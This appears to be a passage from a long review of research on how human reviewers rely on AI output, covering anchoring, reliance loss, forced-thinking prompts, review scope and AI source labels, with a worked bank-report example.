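The prior odds are what the person believed before seeing either the facts or the AI's prediction. Someone who weighs everything correctly has powers of 1, and anchoring on the AI means β is greater than 1. People working alone in the second experiment were right about 62% of the time, so the odds that an average judgement of theirs was right were about 1.6 to 1. For an AI that is right 85% of the time, the odds are 5.7 to 1. If the two disagree and their errors are independent, the odds favour the AI by about 3.5 to 1. Even an unbiased participant who believed the researchers should therefore usually have followed the AI.

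At the AI's true accuracy of 60%, the odds that a prediction was correct were only 1.5 to 1, and they were almost even when the AI disagreed with a participant. Following the AI therefore did participants very little harm overall, which fits their flat scores.

To show that β was greater than 1, the researchers would have needed to know how accurate each participant thought the AI was and how strong the participant's own evidence was. The effect of time does not show this, because an unbiased person would also disagree more often after finding more evidence of her own. Collins adds that we cannot tell from disagreement whether people start from the AI's answer and adjust, or defer to it unless they see a clear reason not to. He also points out that the researchers did not preregister their analysis and reported only one statistical test of the time effect, which barely reached significance.

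He then argues that the usual problem is "anchors being too weak, not too strong". He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. He also reanalyzed forecasting data from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey and found that people who could change ten of a model's forecasts made them less accurate. This is good evidence about average performance, but it is less reassuring for an office that relies on reviewers to catch the AI's occasional serious mistakes, because adjusting too much on routine cases does not make up for missing an auditor's warning.

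The remedy depends on why reviewers follow the AI. If they follow it because someone has exaggerated its accuracy, the bank should correct that claim, but if they follow it because they see its answer first, the bank should change the order.

### Changing the order

Varying the order in which reviewers see information is a cleaner test of anchoring than measuring how often they agree with the AI. An unbiased reviewer who eventually sees the same information should reach the same conclusion in either order.

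Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people four products from Amazon. Some participants rated a product after reading its description, again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews, and again after reading the reviews themselves. Others read the reviews before the summary. The researchers made positive and negative versions of the summaries, so the two sources sometimes conflicted. The summaries had more influence when people saw them before the reviews, whereas the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them, which is a reason to measure the pull of an AI's answer directly instead of asking reviewers about it.

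Part of this pattern could be sensible, because a summary adds little for someone who has just read the reviews, whereas the reviews add detail to a summary. The experiment shows that order can matter, but not that it causes errors, since participants' opinions of a dog leash or a camera could not be right or wrong.

Order made less difference in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of clinicians. Those who used the AI as a first opinion scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who used it as a second opinion scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. Both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources, who scored 75%. The annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues also found no effect of first impressions. Showing the AI's answer first may therefore not always do harm.

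### Following too often and following in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues avoid the argument over names by asking how much score a person loses through the way they use the AI. Appropriate reliance is commonly defined as accepting the AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and researchers still use versions of that definition, for example in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). Guo and colleagues object that this means judging people by outcomes they could not have known. The definition also produces contradictions. A team that does worse than the AI alone seems to be relying on it too little, yet researchers who apply the definition often find that most of the lost score comes from accepting wrong answers, which they call over-reliance.

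They instead take cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. They compare her score with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and then with that of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as she does.

Suppose the analyst disagrees with the AI about 100 yes-or-no claims, 50 about figures in tables and 50 about notes. The AI is right in 80% of the disagreements about tables and 40% of those about notes, and nothing else helps her tell who is right. Her best policy is to follow the AI on tables and trust herself on notes. Instead, she follows it on 40 of the 50 claims about tables and 30 of the 50 about notes.

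| Policy | Right on tables | Right on notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Follow it on tables only | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Follow it 70 times, in the best cases | 40 | 26 | 66 |
| What the analyst does | 34 | 24 | 58 |

She follows the AI 70 times when 50 would be ideal, and loses four right answers as a result (70 − 66). Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. She loses another eight (66 − 58) by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both by the 10 answers that an ideal decision-maker would gain over always following the AI, giving losses of 0.4 and 0.8. A general warning to trust the AI less might recover the four answers, but to recover the other eight she would need information about where the AI tends to go wrong.

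Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering their judgements as well. Researchers can learn little from such a task about how well people combine their judgement with an AI's.

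This helps to explain Collins's observation that, in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, groups that accepted fewer wrong predictions also accepted fewer right ones. In signal-detection terms, that looks more like a change in threshold than a gain in sensitivity. A remedy that makes reviewers flag more predictions, right and wrong alike, may be worth having if missed errors are serious, but it doesn't make reviewers better at telling the two apart.

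The method treats each decision as a choice between two answers, so it does not cover an analyst who guesses 40%, sees the AI's answer of 60%, and settles on 50%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, measures to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

### What happened to 28 pathology experts

Rosbach and colleagues measured these effects in people doing a familiar professional task. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Pathologists need this figure to decide whether a tissue sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Each participant judged 20 images without AI and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

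The researchers had trained the AI, a purpose-built cell detector, on one set of breast-cancer images. It was highly accurate on about half of the study's images and made substantial natural errors on the rest.

The AI helped on average. Without time pressure, the typical estimate was 13.6 points from the true percentage when participants worked alone and 11.7 points when they had the AI. With the countdown, it was 15.3 points off alone and 12.2 with the AI.

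To count harmful changes, the researchers used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of DNA sequencing requires. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the cut-off as the truth. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI (about 7%), a participant who had been correct alone switched to the wrong side, where the AI's answer was. In 29 others, the AI's correct answer led a participant to correct a mistake. The AI improved the average estimate, but more of the switches to its side of the cut-off were harmful than helpful.

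A moderate pull is enough to cause such a reversal. If the true figure is 20%, a pathologist who first says 22%, then sees the AI's 35% and gives it a weight of only 0.46, will end at 28%, on the wrong side.

The 7% is a share of all 560 judgements, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant had already been wrong. Neither kind could produce a harmful reversal, so experts must have fallen for wrong advice in more than 7% of the judgements where a reversal was possible.

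A regression of the final estimates gave a weight of 0.44 to the AI's figure and 0.55 to the participant's earlier estimate. The distance-based version of weight of advice averaged 0.51. Both measures probably overstate the AI's influence, because people seldom give the same visual estimate twice, even without advice. The distance-based measure counts any change as movement towards the AI, so even a participant who ignored the AI would have scored above zero. The AI's figures partly track the truth, so in the regression they would have helped to predict a second unaided estimate too. Some of the 38 harmful reversals could also have happened without the AI. No control group judged the images twice without the AI, so the amount of change to subtract is unknown.

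The same difficulty affects a result in the paper's appendix. Participants put a weight of 0.74 on the AI's figure when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that they could often tell good advice from bad. But the AI was more likely to be closer when a participant's first estimate was unusually poor, and in those cases a second estimate would tend to move towards the truth, and so towards the AI's figure, even without the AI's influence.

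Time pressure from the countdown did not change the number of harmful reversals, which was 19 in both conditions. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points under pressure and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such varied errors, that difference could easily be chance. There is better evidence that people relied on the AI more when they were hurried. The regression weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the distance-based measure rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant change. More experienced participants relied on the AI somewhat less.

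These weights do not show whether the experts trusted the AI too much. That depends on how accurate the AI was compared with them and on how well they could spot its bad estimates. If the experts had relied on it less, they would have avoided some of the 38 reversals but might also have lost some of the 29 corrections.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The most direct defence against anchoring is to withhold the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. For the revenue claim, the software could ask "By how much did group revenue grow?" and reveal the AI's 12% only after the analyst entered a figure. If she entered 7%, the mismatch would give her a specific reason to look again. The bank would also have both estimates it needs to calculate her weight of advice.

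Guo and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that judging a case before seeing the AI's answer helps with only part of the problem. In an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's prediction along with the case, and others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The original paper found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that people who judged first came closer to the ideal amount of reliance on the AI, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

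The clinicians' trial suggests that working alone first may have a drawback. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored notably higher on final diagnoses and next steps, the parts of each case that called for action. Those who worked alone first still benefited from the AI, and their scores for these decisions improved in 36% of cases after they consulted it. When the AI is much more accurate than the reviewer, encouraging her to form and defend her own view could lead her to give its answer too little weight.

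Judging first also takes time, and an analyst who has to find every figure herself loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save. The method suits numbers and classifications, but it is hard to apply to a statement such as "energy prices caused the fall in profit", because asking a reviewer what caused the fall, without mentioning energy prices, amounts to asking her to write part of the report. In code review, an AI's comments may steer the reviewer's search, but withholding them until after a first reading would mean reading the code twice.

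A bank could hide the AI's figure for only a random tenth of numerical claims, which would be enough to monitor how much weight the team gives the AI's figures on average over time. It could then also hide the figure for every claim of a type where wrong numbers do serious damage and its analysts are accurate enough to catch them without the AI.

### Making reviewers think before they accept

Another approach is to show reviewers the AI's answer but make them think before they can accept it. Researchers call these devices cognitive forcing functions, an idea borrowed from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses to consider another diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that these devices reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's recommendations did. However, people tended to perform better with the designs they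 trusted and liked less. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more, so the reviewers most inclined to save effort may gain the least.

The 2021 evidence concerned AI recommendations on single decisions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forced-thought questions on something closer to current AI output, a plan followed by a long draft based on it. Their 214 participants reviewed five writing tasks, including an analysis of product reviews and a set of reorganised meeting minutes. The researchers generated the plans and drafts with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and planted a different error in each of three plans: an inappropriate step, a missing essential step, and irrelevant added steps. Each error carried through to the draft.

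Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Others had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both tasks, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

Ghosh and colleagues found that participants who answered the question about assumptions missed the fewest planted errors and those who answered the what-if question missed the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The result is therefore as consistent with the what-if question increasing missed errors as with the question about assumptions reducing them. This evidence does not support the paper's stronger conclusion that the question about assumptions was the most effective at reducing over-reliance.

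In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had 0.45 times the control group's odds of being right across all five tasks, including the two without errors. If the control group had been right 60% of the time, the assumptions group would have been right about 40% of the time. This conflicts with the paper's simple averages, which show the assumptions group as the most accurate. Until someone explains the conflict, an organisation has no good reason to expect this question to raise its catch rate.

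The study is more informative about mental effort and side effects. Participants found the assumptions question less mentally demanding than the two questions together. They rated the combination as the most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce over-reliance. People who had answered the assumptions question were more likely than the control group to change their rating of whether the output was ready to use, but this difference disappeared after the adjustment. A changed rating also doesn't show that someone found an error. In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions often led participants to return to source material they had overlooked. One participant complained that the what-if question interrupted their thinking.

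The bank could send the analyst back to the source by asking her to enter the page and line that give group revenue for both years. She would then have to find the evidence that could prove the claim wrong. If the bank asked her what the AI assumed about revenue growth, she could speculate without opening the accounts. The bank would still need to compare the page-and-line request with a plain "approve" button on claims with planted errors, and measure both the extra errors caught and the extra time taken.

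## Telling reviewers what to look for

An analyst who resists the AI's influence on every claim she checks will still miss errors in the claims she doesn't check. Which claims she checks depends partly on her instructions. "Check the figures" directs her to the numbers in the report and also shapes what she feels responsible for. If she misses a wrong statement about the auditor, she can reasonably think that someone else should have caught it. The instruction also affects when she stops, because her job is done once she has traced the last figure.

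Reviewers who receive no instruction about scope may make their own assumptions about what to review. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined 2,870 changes to the files that tell AI coding agents how to work on a software project. Only 27.6% of the changes drew a substantive comment on the file. In most of the other cases, reviewers wrote nothing or commented only on the code. Some may have read the file carefully and approved it, but others may not have considered it part of their job.

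### An instruction to look for security problems

The clearest experiment on scope framing comes from code review. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of code that registered users for a web service. The researchers had planted two security flaws. When a database query failed, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break.

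The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group received no special instruction. Another was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and was given an explanation of what a software vulnerability is. The other two groups received the same instruction and a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general security questions, and the other's was tailored, with seven questions that all applied to this code.

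| Instruction | Participants | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper prints the last percentage as 61%, but 28 out of 41 is 68%.

Its summary also states that the instruction made detection eight times as probable. That is impossible, because 8 of 33 people (24%) found at least one flaw without the instruction, and eight times 24% is more than 100%. The figure is an odds ratio. In the three instructed groups together, 84 people found at least one flaw and 33 found neither, so the odds were 84 to 33, or about 2.5. Without the instruction they were 8 to 25, or 0.32, and the ratio of the two is about 8. The probability rose from 24%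 to 72%, a threefold increase.

That is still a very large effect for one sentence of instruction and a definition. The effect was larger for the logged password than for the weak algorithm, but only one person caught the password without the instruction, and the true catch rate in that group could be as high as 16%.

After the review, Braz and colleagues revealed the flaws and asked participants why they had found or missed them. Uninstructed participants who missed the logged password most often said they had concentrated on something other than security, such as the code's readability. Three people said that spotting the weak algorithm was not their responsibility, and one assumed "there would be some separate security assessment". The only uninstructed participant who found the logged password worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs, so in effect this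 person already had a security instruction. Participants gave these explanations after learning the answers, so hindsight may have influenced them, but the explanations fit the difference between the groups.

Participants might also have stopped searching once they had found one flaw. To check, the researchers recalculated the results as if everyone who had found one flaw had found both. The instruction still had a significant effect.

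Part of that effect may have arisen because people who hear that a researcher is interested in security issues infer that the code contains some, and then flag lines on weaker suspicion. Braz and colleagues measured only whether participants found the planted flaws, not how often they raised false alarms, so their results can't show whether the instruction improved sensitivity or lowered the flagging threshold. The gain might also shrink in an office that gives the same instruction every day, once reviewers learn that most code has no security problem. Reviewers seldom report security problems in ordinary code review. In *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 432,585 comments from four open-source projects, read the 20,995 that contained security-related words, and found 614 that identified a security defect, though this count does not show how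 many defects reviewers missed.

Neither checklist did significantly better than the plain instruction, but the groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. For the weak algorithm, the results are compatible with the tailored checklist doing anything from lowering the catch rate by 13 percentage points to raising it by 28. Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 found it helpful. A few ignored it or read it only after finishing the review. Others lacked the knowledge it called for, including one who had thought MD5 was "a good choice".

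The experiment has two further limitations as evidence about reviewing AI output. The researchers wrote the code themselves, so it may not contain the kinds of mistakes that AI systems make. They also removed the other defects they knew of, to keep the test clean, so the study could measure how much focusing on security helped participants find security problems, but not how much it made them miss other defects.

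### What a narrow scope can hide

People concentrating on one task often fail to notice something else in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, about half of the people who watched a ball game and counted the passes did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe later inserted a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan and showed it to 24 radiologists searching for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 20 of the radiologists missed it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than half of those who missed it had looked directly at it. So a record that the bank's analyst opened the page with the auditor's note would not prove that she had taken in the warning.

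Radiologists searching for one thing can miss signs of cancer, as well as irrelevant images such as a gorilla. In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) asked 50 radiologists to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 millimetres in a series of chest scans. The last scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across and swollen lymph nodes. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the scan had shown signs of either. Thirty-three radiologists (66%) missed the mass and 15 (30%) missed the swollen nodes. More experienced radiologists and specialists in chest imaging did no better.

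Williams and colleagues then showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists with a list of possible findings to tick, including a breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Only one radiologist missed the mass, and three missed the nodes. This confirms that radiologists could see both abnormalities when they were looking for them.

The gap between 66% and 3% probably exaggerates what the bank would gain by broadening an instruction. The researchers did not randomly assign radiologists to the two studies. Half of the first group were residents still in training, compared with a sixth of the second. The second group also had two scans to judge instead of seven. Finally, the list named the abnormalities in the scan, which a manager's instruction to "check everything" would not do.

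Hults and colleagues cite a similar comparison using brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing routine readings missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in 55.5 patients on average. But every patient had a lesion, so these figures, like those from the code-review experiment, do not distinguish better detection from being more willing to report.

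A narrower focus does not always measurably reduce what reviewers find elsewhere. In another study that Hults and colleagues describe, researchers showed abdominal scans to 37 radiologists, telling some that the patients were liver donors and others that the patients were kidney donors. The radiologists searched the relevant organ more thoroughly, but did not find significantly more abnormalities there than in the other organ. Unlike the radiologists who had to mark nodules, they were told to report any region that concerned them, so the information about donors may have directed their attention without limiting what they thought they had to report. But the study was small, and each radiologist saw only four scans with abnormalities, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

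Readers can miss errors in text in the same way. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report had an out-of-place sentence in the middle of a passage about bones. For some physicians it was a normal finding from an eye examination, and for others it was a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. Three-quarters of the physicians who had the quotation reported noticing it, compared with 22% of those who had the eye examination finding. Some may have noticed the misplaced finding but not thought it worth mentioning. Even so, the result is worrying for reviewers of AI-written text, where false statements often sound as though they belong.

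The choice of remedy depends partly on whether reviewers know an error might appear. Hults and colleagues report that people who do well on attention tests tend to miss fewer of the things they are looking for, but are hardly better at noticing things they do not expect. Hiring more vigilant reviewers may therefore do little about errors outside the stated scope. Hults and colleagues suggest adding reviewers with different expectations or goals, to whom the same error would be relevant.

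Few experiments have varied the scope of a review while people check AI-written text or code. The studies above used scans, reports and code that involved no AI, so they suggest the likely direction of a scope effect in AI review but not its size. A narrow scope could do more harm with AI if managers base it on the mistakes human authors make. For example, a manager who has never seen a colleague invent a cause for a fall in profit may not think to ask anyone to check for that.

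### Adding "and anything else"

The bank's manager could try to avoid the problem by saying "check the figures, and report anything else that looks wrong". Laboratory experiments suggest that the second half of this instruction will have less effect than the first.

*Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog* (Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe, 2020) asked volunteers to memorise pictures of three particular objects and the names of three categories, such as animals or hats, and then search displays of up to 12 objects for any of these. The particular objects stood for the suspected illness a radiologist has to look for, and the categories for other problems the radiologist should report. The volunteers missed 30% of the category items. Those in *How did I miss that?*, which introduced the task, missed about a third, and both groups knew they were supposed to look for these items.

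Nartker and colleagues tried several remedies, with about a dozen people in each experiment. They first added reminder displays, in which a red box marked one object and participants only had to say whether it was a target. People answered these almost perfectly, so they had not forgotten the categories, but they missed just as many category items in the ordinary displays. Asking separate questions about the particular objects and the categories did not help either, and participants missed 35% of the category items. They did most of their searching before answering the first question, and their second search was often cursory.

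Only a full checklist, which made participants answer "yes" or "no" for each of the six targets, clearly helped. With it, they missed about 18% of the category items but took much longer, about 8.5 seconds per display. The prevalence effect may explain some of the improvement, because category items appeared in 18% of the displays in this experiment, compared with 10% in the earlier ones.

Unlike the checklists in these studies, those tested by Braz and colleagues had no measurable benefit. One possible explanation is that a checklist does more to widen what a reviewer looks for than to help her find it. In the laboratory task and the second scan study, the lists prompted people to consider things they might otherwise have neglected. In the code-review experiment, everyone who received a checklist had already heard that security was the topic, and both flaws were security flaws. No experiment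 has tested this explanation directly. Requiring an answer to every item may also matter, since some of the code reviewers barely used their lists.

If that explanation is right, the bank's checklist should list the kinds of error that analysts tend to forget, such as an omitted auditor's warning, and require an answer for each, rather than repeat "check the figures" in 20 different ways. However, a long list takes time to complete, and a list of any length will leave out errors that nobody anticipated.

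### One broad pass or several narrow ones

Suppose a batch of AI-written reports contains 30 wrong figures and 30 wrong statements about other matters. The table gives invented results for an analyst who has the same amount of time under each of two instructions.

| Instruction | Wrong figures caught | Other errors caught | All errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Check everything" | 18 of 30 (60%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
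| "Check the figures" | 24 of 30 (80%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

If the bank had planted only wrong figures, it would conclude that the narrow instruction had raised the catch rate by 20 points. In fact, its analyst would be missing three more errors per batch. If *p* is the share of errors that fall inside the narrow scope, the change in the overall catch rate is:

change = p × (gain inside the scope) − (1 − p) × (loss outside it)

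With *p* at 0.5, the net change is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30, a loss of 5 points. Reviewers would catch more errors overall with the narrow instruction only if wrong figures made up over 60% of the total. If missing one of the other errors cost the bank twice as much as missing a wrong figure, the threshold would rise to 75%. The bank therefore needs to know what kinds of errors its AI system makes before it narrows the scope.

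The bank could ask the analyst to make one pass for figures and another for everything else, instead of choosing between the instructions. Some research on visual search supports this. In *Attentional Control via Parallel Target-Templates in Dual-Target Search*, people looking for a single target answered correctly on 90% of displays with four items and 78% of those with 16. When they looked for two targets at once, the figures fell to 81% and 67%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews similar findings with airport-style X-ray images. People searching for one colour can mostly ignore the others, but when they search for two very different colours, they also waste time on items that have neither.

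Two separate searches take longer than one, though, so higher accuracy in each does not mean that an analyst who has only an hour will catch more errors. She may also rush the second search, as Nartker and colleagues' participants did. The benefit of looking for one thing at a time may be smaller in text, because a wrong claim about energy prices does not stand out the way a coloured object does.

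The bank could also give each pass to a different person. Suppose one analyst checks the figures and gets the results in the second row of the table, while another checks everything else and does equally well in her own area, catching 24 of the other errors and 6 of the wrong figures. If analysts' misses are independent, this pair will catch about 50 errors, compared with about 48 for two analysts given the broad instruction, a gain that hardly justifies reorganising the work.

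But reviewers' misses are unlikely to be independent, because some errors are hard for everyone and both analysts start from the same AI draft. In the worst case, the second analyst with broad instructions would miss everything the first missed, and together they would catch only 33 errors. Two analysts with different scopes would catch 48 even if their misses overlapped as much as possible, because each would catch 24 in her own area. The main advantage of splitting the scope is therefore protection against reviewers who miss the same things. The bank can measure how much its analysts' misses overlap by giving several of them the same planted errors.

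Software engineers have been testing this idea since the 1990s, with mixed results. In perspective-based reading, team members read the same document from different points of view, such as a user's and a tester's. *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) combined experiments on teams that inspected software requirements. Teams using the method were more effective than unguided teams but less effective than teams with checklists. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias, so even the advantage over unguided review is uncertain.

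One of the reviewers could be an AI system. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* found that AI reviewers of agent instruction files commented disproportionately on formatting and the syntax of embedded code, and paid less attention than people did to whether an instruction was true, complete or out of date. This suggests a division of work that a team could test, with software checking formatting and syntax while people concentrate on truth and completeness. However, the study counted the concerns that reviewers raised rather than the errors they caught, and nobody had assigned the two groups different scopes. The pattern may also change as AI reviewers improve.

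Dividing the work can also leave gaps. If one analyst checks the figures and another checks the legal risks, each may assume that the other has read the auditor's note, much as the code reviewer assumed that someone else would assess security. The bank should make one of them responsible for anything that neither assignment covers.

That person could read the report before learning which errors the bank is most worried about. Nartker and colleagues mention that some clinicians work this way, looking at an image with no specific question in mind before finding out why the patient needed a scan. They did not test the practice. The bank could compare this approach with a single broad pass and with split scopes, keeping total staff time the same in each condition. Some of the planted errors should be of a kind that none of the instructions mention.

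## Telling reviewers where the output came from and how good it is

Before reading an output, reviewers may learn who or what produced it, whether it is finished, or how often the system makes mistakes. This information may improve their judgement, or it may only change how readily they flag problems.

### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested a source label on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's answers to a five-part exercise, with each part marked correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI system had. The suggestion was too harsh in one version of the exercise, where four parts were correct and the fair grade was 8, and too lenient in the other, where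 one part was correct and the fair grade was 2. The researchers assigned the label and the version at random, then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one.

| Suggested grade of 5 | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.386 | 1.586 | 0.302 |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.942 | 1.818 | −0.120 |

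Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the gap 22% larger when the grade was too harsh. The two unadjusted averages differ by only 0.200, or about 14%. The 22% comes from dividing the adjusted difference, 0.302, by the colleague group's average. The adjustment allows for characteristics such as the teachers' subject, county, age and usual leniency. Either calculation is defensible, because the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from about 0.10 to 0.50, or an increase of 7% to 36%.

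The label had a small effect compared with the error that remained. Even teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair one, nearly half the original 3-point error. Anchoring on the suggested 5 may explain some of that gap, but no group graded the work without a suggestion, and some teachers may have marked more strictly than the answer list implied.

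When the grade was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. The confidence interval ran from about −0.63 to 0.41, so an effect as large as the one for harsh grades is still possible. The paper reports that a combined analysis found a significant difference between the harsh and lenient results. But if the two estimates in the table are treated as independent, the difference is 0.42, with an interval from about −0.1 to 1.0, which includes zero. A second study is therefore needed to test whether people defer to AI mainly when it is strict. Until then, the bank should plant errors in both directions, such as overstating revenue growth in some claims and understating it in others.

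The experiment also can't show whether the label changed the teachers' sensitivity or their flagging threshold. Every suggested grade was wrong, so there were no false alarms to count.

### Why opinions given afterwards cannot explain the grades

After grading, the teachers rated the colleague or AI from −5 to +5 on five qualities, including ability and responsibility. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through some intermediate variable and a part that does not:

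total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

If the intermediate variable is rated ability, *a* is how much the AI label changes the rating, and *b* is how much the grading gap changes with each extra point of rated ability among teachers who saw the same label. If the label raised rated ability by 1 point and each extra point was associated with a gap 0.2 larger, the indirect effect would be 1 × 0.2 = 0.2.

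For the harsh grade, Goulas and colleagues found an indirect effect of 0.218 through ability and 0.143 through responsibility. They divided each by the total effect of 0.300 and concluded that ability explains 73% of the label's effect and responsibility 47%. These percentages add up to 120%, so they cannot be separate shares. Teachers who thought a grader was able probably also tended to think it was responsible, and each analysis counted some of the same influence.

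The direction is harder to explain. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers let the AI's harsh grade stand because they thought the AI more able than a colleague. Yet the paper also reports that teachers rated colleagues as more able than the AI, whether the grade was harsh or lenient. In that case *a* is negative, and *a* × *b* can be positive only if *b* is negative too. Teachers who thought highly of the grader would then have ended up closer to the fair grade, which is the opposite of deferring to the grader. Goulas and colleagues note that the AI's disadvantage in rated ability was smaller when the grade was harsh, but teachers still rated it below a colleague.

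Even without this conflict, the analysis could not show that opinions caused the grades. The study randomized which label each teacher saw, but not her opinion of the grader. A teacher who had just accepted the 5 might have justified her decision by rating the grader as able. Another might have accepted the grade and clicked on favourable ratings because she was in a hurry. Both would create a link between ratings and grades even if opinions had no influence on the grades. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that the results are only suggestive. They asked for the ratings last because asking earlier could have affected the grades. A better test would vary the opinion itself, for example by randomly assigning teachers to see different records of the grader's past accuracy.

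### AI labels in other kinds of review

Telling Microsoft engineers whether a piece of code's author had used AI did not detectably change their ratings of the code or its author, or how many comments they wrote. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 engineers to review the same four pieces of code, each shown with a short note about AI use and the author's rank, either junior or very senior. An earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company found that reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but only reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves gave lower ratings. The results may differ because nearly all the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code. Some may also have overlooked the note, since the researchers did not check whether each participant had noticed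 it.

Engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when they thought a senior colleague had written it, but they wrote about as many comments either way. A label can therefore change reviewers' opinion of a piece of work without changing how much they criticise it. Ratings and comment counts don't measure how many of the planted bugs the engineers found or how closely they read the code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time (2026)* examined how closely people read code by tracking the eyes of 32 participants.

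Studies of readers similarly show that an AI label can lower people's opinion of a text without measurably reducing its influence on them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content (2025)* found that British adults thought an article was less accurate if it had an AI label. But in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, political messages changed people's views by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, and labelling them as AI-written rather than human-written made no significant difference. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief in the label does not explain the result.

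A label may also do little to weaken an anchor. Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, asked 273 people to estimate teams' chances of winning matches at the 2024 Olympics. Before most estimates, participants saw a probability that was deliberately a little too high or too low and supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. The high figures were about 15 points above the low ones, and estimates made after seeing them were 4.75 points higher. The effect was 1.3 points larger with the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance. About half the participants said neither source had helped them, but the figures still moved these participants' estimates by 2.7 points.

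van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, looked more closely at how a label affects a decision. In two experiments, each with 46 participants from an online platform, people saw X-rays with advice on whether a bone was broken and pressed a key to agree or disagree. They took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to advice from an "AI" than to advice from "other participants", and 47 milliseconds longer than when the advice came from "radiologists".

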